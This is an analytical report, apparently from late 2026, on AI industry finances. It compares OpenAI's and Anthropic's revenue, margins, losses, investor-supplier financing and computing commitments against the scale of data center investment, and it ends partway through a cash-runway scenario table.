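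The $50 billion pace is the weakest input. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, though *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method similar to Anthropic's, which combines active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage. The figure does fit the reported revenue. In late May, Evans wrote that OpenAI's pace had apparently just passed $30 billion. If it rose in a straight line from a little over $30 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September, revenue for the quarter would have been about $10 billion.

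In March, Thompson claimed that OpenAI was adding $1 billion of annualized revenue a week. That was too high then, but it is roughly right for the summer. OpenAI's quarterly revenue multiplied by four is $27 billion for the second quarter and $40 billion for the third, an increase of $13 billion in 13 weeks.

OpenAI should therefore beat its projection by about 16%, a far smaller margin than Anthropic's.

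The outlook for 2027 is worse. In October OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). At the end of November it was at about $50 billion, roughly 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected around $62 billion by then. Reaching $70 billion would require 40% growth in a month. If annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027, OpenAI would miss its $60 billion forecast for that year.

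### Business customers, coding and advertising

OpenAI seems to have reached $30 billion with a different mix of revenue than it planned. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most revenue now came from businesses. OpenAI also told Fortune that its annualized business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. If businesses accounted for half of its $50 billion in annualized revenue in September, they had added about $12.5 billion in three months, or more than 60% of OpenAI's growth. These figures aren't directly comparable with the planned $20 billion from ChatGPT, because businesses subscribe to ChatGPT too.

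Coding was probably a large part of this, but OpenAI does not seem to have published revenue for Codex, its coding agent. TheWhiteBox's *A final answer* reports that Codex had millions of users and that usage was growing by more than 70% a month. At that rate, usage would rise about 24-fold in six months. Revenue would rise less, because many people use Codex on fixed-price plans and OpenAI was cutting prices.

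OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 to earn money from people who don't subscribe. It told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue that year, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The 2030 figure assumes 2.75 billion weekly users.

The annualized pace of ChatGPT ad revenue reached $100 million in under two months and $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30. If the pace rose in a straight line between these figures, ad revenue for 2026 would be somewhat less than $1 billion, or roughly a third of the projection. Even the Cyber Monday pace, which may not last, is only 6% of OpenAI's total.

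### A loss far above $14 billion

The documents PC Gamer describes projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. They were badly out of date, since they put 2025 revenue at only $4 billion. By late 2025, OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its 2026 revenue, or about $17 billion on revenue of $30 billion.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third. The combined loss of $21 billion is 50% more than the $14 billion projected for the whole year. The adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it raises that quarter's operating loss to $13.5 billion, almost as much as the projected loss for the year. Forlini reports that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. Cash burn and operating loss are different measures,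 but both are far above what the company had planned.

Given its losses, OpenAI may have used low prices to drive its growth. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), the adjusted loss fell from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, and lower prices contributed to the sales growth. Because prices fell, usage grew by more than revenue. For example, if the average price fell by 30%, usage would need to more than double for revenue to rise by half.

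Demand at a price below the cost of serving customers would be weak evidence that AI can repay its investors. But a company can also lose money because it is training new models and expanding. Friar, an OpenAI executive, said in November 2025 that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to, but the claim was unaudited and came a year before the latest price cuts.

### Did Anthropic take OpenAI's customers?

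Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | 55% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 37% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 37% |

OpenAI's revenue grew in both quarters, and the two companies' combined revenue rose about 2.6-fold, so Anthropic did not grow only by taking OpenAI's existing business.

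Anthropic could still have won sales that OpenAI would otherwise have made. OpenAI had been growing about 3.4-fold a year, or 36% a quarter. At that rate, its second-quarter revenue would have been about $7.7 billion instead of $6.7 billion. That $1 billion shortfall equals about 15% of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic added in the same quarter. The loss to Anthropic could be larger, because better coding agents might have sped up OpenAI's growth if Claude had not existed. But even if it were three times as large, more than half of Anthropic's increase would be new spending.

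OpenAI seems to have won some business back in the third quarter. It added $3.3 billion, up from $1 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's increase shrank from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Together they added $8.7 billion, up from $7.8 billion. This supports Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic slowed because rivals caught up, and it counts against the idea that customers in general were reaching their limits.

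Market share is harder to measure than growth because OpenAI counts only its own portion of some sales through partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that a widely reported September figure of $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's $50 billion run rate using Anthropic's method. The Financial Times had attributed its own correction to a miscalculation. If the $70 billion figure is accurate, customers were paying almost as much for OpenAI's models as for Anthropic's, whose run rate was about $71 billion. However, OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure and has not published the calculation.

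According to *Demand and revenue gap*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution. The estimate also predates the surge, so it doesn't cover changes in 2026. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic already led among businesses before the surge, which fits the evidence that most of the growth came from existing customers buying more.

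### Counting the same dollar twice

Revenue for the whole industry is harder to measure because AI companies sell to one another. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 to Cursor, the coding company. Cursor pays about $60 of this to Anthropic or OpenAI to use their models, and the model developer pays about $30 to a cloud provider for computing power.

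| Company | Revenue it reports | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Anthropic or OpenAI | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Total | $190 | $90 | $100 |

Each company is right to report its own revenue, but adding the three figures together counts $100 of customer spending as $190. The same double counting affects evidence about demand. Cursor passed $2 billion of annualized revenue in early 2026, about 60% of it from large companies. If Cursor paid its model suppliers 60% of its revenue, the same share as in the example, those suppliers would also count $1.2 billion of it as their own revenue.

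Exponential View avoids the problem by crediting each company only with what it keeps. Its analysts built estimated profit-and-loss and cash-flow statements for every major company and added up the value each layer of the industry contributed. They estimated that customers spent $110 billion on generative AI in the twelve months to June 2026, with the annualized pace reaching $175 billion by the end of that period. In late August, You and Bye cited a newer Exponential View estimate of nearly $200 billion.

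The June pace was about 1.6 times the past year's revenue, the ratio that steady growth of 10% a month would produce. At that rate, spending triples in a year. The estimate relies on guesses about private companies' accounts, so the exact total is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be very far off for growth to be slow.

Other estimates of the "AI market" differ far more than errors of this kind could explain, because they measure different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four for 2025: $37 billion from Menlo, $100–135 billion from a sum of vendors' run rates, $307 billion from the research firm IDC, and $1.478 trillion from Gartner. Menlo counts only what US businesses spend on generative AI, while Gartner counts all AI spending worldwide. Exponential View's measure is more useful than either for assessing the demand claim, because it covers customers everywhere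 and counts their spending only once.

### How widely demand had spread

OpenAI's growth fits Lee's description in Understanding AI of demand that was "healthy across the industry." Its revenue grew 18% even in a weak second quarter, equivalent to 94% a year. A company growing this quickly can still disappoint its investors and lose ground to a rival.

The evidence of demand is thinner for other model developers. You and Bye note that every other company focused on developing models, including France's Mistral and the Chinese labs, had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Google is a much bigger competitor, but its AI sales are mixed in with the rest of its business.

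Growth appears to have been concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic, based on Exponential View's totals. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, reports that customers worldwide spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* puts spending outside China at $25 billion. The two companies took in about $10.4 billion that quarter, roughly a third of the worldwide total. By August, their combined revenue pace was $105 billion, more than half of the nearly $200 billion total.

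| Annualized customer spending | First quarter | August | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through OpenAI and Anthropic | $42 billion | $105 billion | 150% |
| Everything else | $78 billion | up to $95 billion | up to 22% |
| Total | $120 billion | up to $200 billion | up to 67% |

The second row is a rough figure, found by subtracting estimates that used different methods and dates. It may also include the share Microsoft keeps when it sells OpenAI's models. Still, growth of about a fifth in half a year is healthy by ordinary standards, though much slower than the leaders' growth. Lee was right that demand extended beyond Anthropic, but the rest of the industry was not growing fast enough to make up for a slowdown at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

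DeLong raises a different doubt, about why customers were paying. They may find AI useful now, or they may be building skills they expect to need for later models. DeLong doesn't think anyone knows which. Spending to prepare for later models could stop abruptly if those models disappointed.

OpenAI's flat autumn is the first real test of whether demand could weaken. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than the company expected in October and November. People familiar with the matter mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini adds that Google's new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

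Business customers were probably switching providers more than cutting back, since Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone. That explanation fits consumers less well because they make up a small part of Anthropic's business. Some may have moved to Google, or ChatGPT may be running out of people willing to subscribe.

Even if customers only switched providers, the companies that built data centers for OpenAI could suffer. The day after the Journal's report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, partly because its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat.

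## What the revenue cost to earn and who financed it

A company can sell a lot of a product by charging less than it costs to provide. OpenAI's losses are large enough that this could be happening in AI. If Anthropic had grown this way, its sales would be weak evidence that customers will pay enough for AI to repay investors.

### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for Anthropic is mostly the computing power that runs Claude. That cost excludes training new models. The Information reported that Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, which means the company spent $1.94 on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic expected a 50% margin for the year.

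In January 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic had cut this estimate to 40%, because running its models on Google's and Amazon's servers had cost 23% more than expected. The figures are consistent, since a 50% margin means costs of 50 cents per dollar of revenue, and a 23% increase brings those costs to about 62 cents, leaving a margin of about 38%.

Anthropic's accounts combine the cost of computing for customers with the cost of computing for training and research, so the cut can't be confirmed from them. In the worst case, if all $5.6 billion of computing in the second quarter of 2026 had gone to customers, Anthropic would still have had 52% of its $11.6 billion in revenue left after paying for it. The same calculation gives 42% for the third quarter.

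The true margin was probably much higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the margin on running models for customers rose from 38% to over 70% as run-rate revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion, according to Galileo Research (2026). The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives an even higher figure. If that figure measures the same margin, about $1.7 billion of second-quarter computing spending went to serving customers and $3.8 billion to training and research. At 70%, the split would be about $3.5 billion and $2.1 billion.

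These estimates probably leave out the cloud marketplaces' share of each sale, which Anthropic records as a sales cost. If that share is 6–10% of total revenue, as Axios' source estimated, a 70% margin drops to 60–64%, which is still far from selling at a loss.

Some individual subscriptions may be an exception. Willison used about $1,200 worth of Claude Code, at API prices, in 30 days on a $100 plan. If serving that usage cost 30% of the API price, Anthropic spent about $360 on a customer who paid $100. Most subscribers presumably use much less, and Sacra reports that subscriptions brought in only 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

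### Close to breaking even

Operating profit is a stricter test than gross margin because it also deducts the cost of training, salaries and marketing. Franzen gives the main expenses for the first half of 2026. The "other" line in the table is the remainder.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 100% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 55% |
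| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Other operating expenses | about $1.71 billion | 10% |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | 4% |

A year earlier, Anthropic's computing had cost about twice its revenue. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had reserved in advance. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare reserving capacity to an airline leasing planes, which it has to pay for whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so an unexpected rise or fall in sales changes its revenue without changing its computing bill much.

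| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | about −$0.6 billion | about $2.2 billion | $2.46 billion |

The adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. An engineer who receives $300,000 in cash and $200,000 in shares costs Anthropic $500,000 under standard accounting rules but $300,000 by the adjusted measure. Existing shareholders bear the other $200,000, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own. Anthropic will presumably keep paying people this way, so I would not treat the adjusted figure as its real profit.

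There is a stronger case for excluding the charitable gifts. Anthropic matches its employees' donations with its own shares, which produced a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter, and charges that large may not recur often. If only that charge were excluded, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on this charity charge and on $5.0 billion of short-term computing. The explanation is credible, because a price about 11% lower for that computing would have erased the loss, and long-term capacity is significantly cheaper. But Nolan reports that the computing expense also pushed the adjusted margin down from 19% to 15%, so the charity charge does not account for all of the deterioration.

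A reduced rate for computing power may have inflated the second-quarter profit. Analytics Drift points out that SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, charged less in May and June. Anthropic would have paid $2.5 billion for those two months at the full rate, so a saving of 39% would equal the entire operating profit. However, Anthropic was still moving onto SpaceX's machines, and it may have paid less because it was using fewer of them.

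Anthropic's operating loss over the first nine months was $1.26 billion, or about 4% of revenue. The company was roughly breaking even while paying to train new models, so its growth had not depended on losses anywhere near as large as OpenAI's.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was more than a hundred times its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

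Suppose an investor lends a startup $100, and the loan will convert into 10 shares. When each share is worth $10, the company records a debt of $100. If the shares rise to $50, the 10 shares it owes are worth $500, and it has to record the extra $400 as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. When the loan converts, the company hands over the 10 shares it promised at the start, and the debt disappears.

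Changes like this in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts accounted for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss. Franzen lists another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. Adding the operating loss brings the total to $81.8 billion, about $1.1 billion more than the reported net loss. Interest on the company's cash probably accounts for most of that difference.

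*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon held all of the notes still outstanding at the end of September. Zinner puts the original loans at $6.2 billion. Anthropic recorded the notes as a debt of $130.5 billion, about 21 times as much, and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion.

The charge reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, who will give up a very valuable stake in return for a fairly small loan. But that cost comes from raising money early, not from serving customers in 2026. The same rules would have produced a gain if Anthropic's value had fallen, so the net loss is nearly useless for judging whether the company sells Claude profitably.

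### How much cash came in

Anthropic's operating cash flow was positive for the first time in the first half, at $3.93 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company spent $482 million on buildings and equipment, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls this spending surprisingly small.

Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to timing. If a customer pays $100 in June for usage in July, and Anthropic pays its June computing bill in August, June's cash flow makes the business look better than it was. Comparing cash flow with adjusted operating income and interest shows roughly how large this effect was. First-half interest is the $1.1 billion estimated above, and Strauss and O'Reilly give the total for nine months.

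| 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Interest received | about $1.1 billion | about $1.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $3.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Timing and other items | about $1.2 billion | about −$1.1 billion | about $0.1 billion |

Timing and other items therefore supplied perhaps a third of the first-half cash flow, but most of that reversed in the next three months, so they made little difference over the nine months. Interest earned on money that investors had put in provided more than a third of the cash flow. Without it, Anthropic's operations would have brought in about $4.2 billion.

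Before the S-1 was public, PitchBook (2026) judged Anthropic's use of capital much more harshly, saying the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion without producing any free cash flow over its lifetime. But Anthropic had raised most of that money recently and had not spent it. Mowshowitz puts the total raised at $141 billion and the amount still on hand at $131 billion, which would mean Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of investors' money to reach annual sales of tens of billions.

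Cash flow may become a less reliable guide to Anthropic's costs as the company leases more equipment. Broadcom, which supplies some of its chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A billion dollars of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years if Anthropic repaid nothing before then. Until it repaid the notes, Anthropic could use the chips without that rent reducing its cash.

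### What falling prices do to margins

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Whether this hurts an AI company's margin depends on how quickly its own costs fall. If a task sells for $10 and costs $4 to serve, and the price then drops 13-fold to about $0.77, the company loses money on the task unless its serving cost also falls below $0.77.

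| | Price | Cost to serve | Gross margin | Gross profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10.00 | $4.00 | 60% | $6.00 |
| Cost falls 13-fold | $0.77 | $0.31 | 60% | $0.46 |
| Cost falls 10-fold | $0.77 | $0.40 | 48% | $0.37 |
| Cost falls 5-fold | $0.77 | $0.80 | −4% | −$0.03 |

Even if the margin stays at 60%, the company has to sell 13 times as many tasks to make the same gross profit. More efficient models help because they let the company serve more tasks on chips it has already reserved. Cheaper chips help less, since the company may still have to pay higher prices under older contracts.

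Anthropic has mostly avoided price falls on this scale because its customers keep moving to newer models. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens in February, and Sacra lists Opus 5.5 at $4, a cut of only 20%. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for harder work, costs $10. Discounts and price cuts reduced revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter sales.

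Staying ahead is expensive, however. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of a given capability falls about 3.6-fold in six months, so a rival that matched today's Claude by then might charge little more than a quarter of today's price. Anthropic can keep its high gross margin only by continuing to train better models, so training is closer to a running cost than to an investment it could stop making. This is a good reason to give the operating result more weight than the 70% margin.

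### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude to their cloud customers. In the first half of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion, according to Zinner. Lorica reports that Microsoft and Nvidia invested in January in return for Anthropic's promise to spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. By November, Anthropic owed the three cloud companies at least $276 billion over the coming years (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

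Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion more but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A revenue shortfall could therefore delay some of Google's money when Anthropic most needs it.

If Amazon buys $5 billion of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's cloud, the arrangement inflates Amazon's sales.

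| | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, after both payments | No change | No change |
| Revenue | Up $5 billion | No change |
| Operating expenses | Up by the cost of providing the service | Up $5 billion |
| Shares | Owns $5 billion more of Anthropic | Has issued $5 billion more |

Anthropic's revenue stays the same, and its operating result gets worse. The same is true of the Broadcom notes, which resemble the loans that Lucent and Nortel made to their customers during the telecom boom. The notes could inflate Broadcom's sales but not Anthropic's.

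It's hard to say how much of the cloud companies' growth depends on such money. Strauss and O'Reilly criticize Anthropic for not disclosing what it pays each cloud company or how much it earns through each one's marketplace. Ehsan notes that Amazon doesn't say how much of its cloud business's $46 billion in third-quarter revenue came from Anthropic. If Anthropic spread its minimum commitment of $110 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay Amazon about $11 billion a year, or 6% of that business's annualized revenue. Smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic much more. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal at least 39% of revenue at Broadcom, SpaceX and the cloud company Akamai.

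Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. The paper gains on that stake come from the same rise in Anthropic's value that produces huge paper losses for Anthropic.

Anthropic did not need its investors' money to pay for computing in 2026, because its operating cash flow was positive after it paid its suppliers. It did need outside money in 2025, when its computing costs exceeded its revenue. OpenAI still had a much larger gap between its costs and its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that OpenAI had $34 billion of costs against $13.07 billion of revenue and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, one of its investors.

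Some of Anthropic's revenue could still come from investors' money by another route, because all three cloud companies also buy Claude for their own use or products. No figure for these purchases has been published, but they can't exceed the combined purchases of Anthropic's five largest customers, which supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Excluding all revenue from those five would still leave Anthropic with about $24.9 billion, well above the $15.2 billion it had forecast for the whole year.

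This limit would not hold if Anthropic counted marketplace sales as sales to the end customers but left out the cloud companies' own purchases, but that seems unlikely. About 44% of revenue comes through three marketplaces, so at least one must account for more than 14%, yet no customer exceeds 10%. Anthropic therefore appears to count the businesses that use Claude as its customers, and a cloud company that uses Claude itself should be one of them.

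### Customers who spend venture capital

Venture capital does become Anthropic's revenue when startups spend it on Claude. Suppose a coding startup collects $50 from its users and pays Anthropic $80 for the models behind its product. Anthropic records $80 of revenue, of which the users funded $50 and the startup's investors funded $30. That $30 could disappear if the investors stopped funding the startup.

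When a startup is funded by venture capital, only the part of its model bill that exceeds what its own customers pay depends directly on investors. If Cursor passes 60% of its revenue on to model developers, for example, its customers are paying the whole model bill, and investors are covering other costs, such as salaries.

Anthropic doesn't publish its revenue from venture-funded customers, so outsiders can't measure it. For example, if startups supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and investors covered half of their bills, about $4.2 billion of the $33.2 billion would have come from venture capital. Investors would have had to fund 54% of Anthropic's sales over the nine months for the revenue that remained to be as low as the $15.2 billion forecast for the full year. That is hard to believe when its customers include Meta, Uber, Salesforce and Deloitte.

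A smaller share could still hurt Anthropic in a downturn. Startups would find it harder to raise money, so Anthropic could lose sales just as its own financing became more expensive.

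## Whether revenue can support the investment and the share price

Strong sales can make overbuilding worse if they lead companies to build more, as they did in 2026. In March, Thompson cited a forecast of more than $700 billion of private spending on AI for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected $720–740 billion of capital expenditure, up from about $640 billion in January. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

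### The ratio of investment to revenue, a year later

The ratio that alarmed people in 2025, about six dollars of data center investment for each dollar of generative AI revenue, compared full-year totals. Exponential View's newest revenue figure, nearly $200 billion in August 2026, is an annualized pace, so using it would make the new ratio look better than the old one. Revenue for all of 2026 should be about $170 billion if the pace has risen only a little since August.

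The investment figures also need adjusting, because the $370 billion for 2025 covered only data centers, while capital expenditure includes things like Amazon's warehouses. If data center investment roughly doubles along with TrendForce's total, it will be about $760 billion in 2026.

| | Investment | Full-year revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $370 billion | $60 billion | 6.2 |
| 2026, data centers (estimate) | $760 billion | $170 billion | 4.5 |
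| 2026, four hyperscalers | $730 billion | $170 billion | 4.3 |
| 2026, nine cloud providers | $957 billion | $170 billion | 5.6 |

The second row is the closest match to the 2025 calculation. The ratio has fallen by about a quarter because revenue nearly tripled while investment doubled, but the gap between investment and revenue grew from about $310 billion to $590 billion. Dividing by August's annualized revenue instead would lower the ratio to 3.8, but the further drop would come entirely from treating August's sales as if they had lasted the whole year.

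TrendForce expects the nine companies it tracks to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 57%. If data center investment grew that much and customers' spending stayed at August's pace, the ratio would return to six. Part of the increase comes from more expensive components, so spending is rising faster than computing capacity.

The ratio doesn't show how much revenue the companies need to justify the investment. For a rough estimate, suppose the four hyperscalers spend 65% of their $730 billion on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centers, the same split as Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. Suppose also that the equipment lasts six years and the buildings 25, and that investors want a 10% return. The 2026 investment alone would then have to bring in about $137 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. If the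 equipment lasted only three years, it would have to bring in about $219 billion a year.

Customers were paying nearly $200 billion a year for generative AI in August, and some of that went to application makers and model developers. The hyperscalers also use the same machines to earn money from advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Even so, current AI revenue can't repay several years of building at this rate, so the investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

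The hyperscalers also have less room for error than they did in 2025, when most of them could easily pay for construction out of profits. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, at $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's shortfall came mainly from capital expenditure, and partly from a European fine and a build-up of inventory. Google had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

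Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plan and that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon can probably borrow whatever it needs. But by the fall of 2026, it was harder to argue that AI differs from railroads because rich companies are paying for it out of profits.

### Kedrosky's case for a glut

Paul Kedrosky's argument would hold even if demand were strong. He told Thompson that each railroad company hoped to be the one that survived and bought up the others, so it kept building even when its lines lost money. The building left track that owners later abandoned and led to a series of financial crashes, beginning in 1873, that destroyed many companies and banks. Kedrosky hears the same ambition in the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that only one, two or maybe three AI companies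 will be left.

Suppose four companies each build enough data centers to serve half the market. Together they will have built twice what customers need, even if all four predicted total demand correctly. Anthropic's revenue does not solve this problem and may encourage rivals to build more.

*Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) also covers how the boom is financed. Kedrosky writes that most Western bubbles came from one or more of government, technology, real estate and credit, and that AI combines all four. A developer who leases a building to a hyperscaler sees a very safe tenant, and a lender sees a safe developer, so everyone can act sensibly and still produce too many data centers. Trouble could start in any of the four areas. He says he underestimated how closely governments would become involved and how fragile this would make the boom.

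The incentive to overbuild is real and is the best part of his case. His claim that an AI boom without a crash would be the first in modern economic history is less convincing. It relies on a handful of famous buildouts that people remember partly because they ended badly. He also doesn't say how much spending would be too much, so it is hard to tell what evidence would change his mind.

### Computing was scarce in 2026

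The main reply to Kedrosky is that companies couldn't get enough computing power in 2026. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing on expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter. Even MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that there is a shortage but predicts it will be temporary.

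Both sides can be right because, according to Fortune (2026), data centers come into use one to two years after they are ordered. Most of the capacity in use in 2026 was ordered in 2024 and 2025. The shortage is good evidence that the companies accused of overbuilding in 2025 had not built too much. It is much weaker evidence about whether the $730 billion they are spending now is too much, because that money will mostly supply customers in 2027 and later.

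More efficient models could also turn the shortage into a glut. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If every developer managed this, customers would need to use about ten times as much AI to keep the same machines busy. They might well, since usage has risen very quickly as prices have fallen. The rent for older chips is probably the best early sign of a glut, because owners would have to cut it when better machines became easy to get.

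### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Data center owners are counting on customers such as Anthropic, whose November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule used to calculate the yearly averages below.

| Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
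| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first two rows add up to the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $39 billion. The first row alone is 79% higher than that rate.

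The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings reported a smaller total from the October filing, $795 billion over ten years, of which $516 billion was "broadly non-cancelable" (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026, *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*). The filing left the overall total blank, so the $795 billion presumably comes from adding up the agreements it described.

The November figure is about $106 billion higher, perhaps mostly because it runs to 2045 and includes leases that have not begun. Anthropic may also have signed new contracts. No published reconciliation shows how much each factor contributed. If the same share of the November total (about 65%) is non-cancelable, that comes to roughly $585 billion.

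Anthropic could cancel some of its spending commitments in a downturn, so its firm commitments are smaller than the total. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay that amount through May 2029, but that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave after paying for about three more months, or $3.75 billion, but it can't leave its take-or-pay contracts this way.

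In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) describes the total as nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. That description makes the commitments sound too much like debt. A borrower has already spent the money, whereas Anthropic will receive computing power in return for most of these payments and can sell what it produces. The danger is that the payments are largely fixed, while about 80% of revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage at any time.

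### If sales stopped growing

To gauge roughly how serious this danger is, suppose Anthropic pays exactly what the schedule shows, buys no other computing, and keeps its other cash costs at their third-quarter level of about $19 billion a year. It starts with about $210 billion, which is the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand plus roughly $80 billion from selling shares in November.

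| Annual revenue | Cash flow, first year | Cash flow per year, October 2027 to December 2030 | Cash at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54 billion (a third below October's pace) | −$35 billion | −$82 billion | Runs out in late 2029 |
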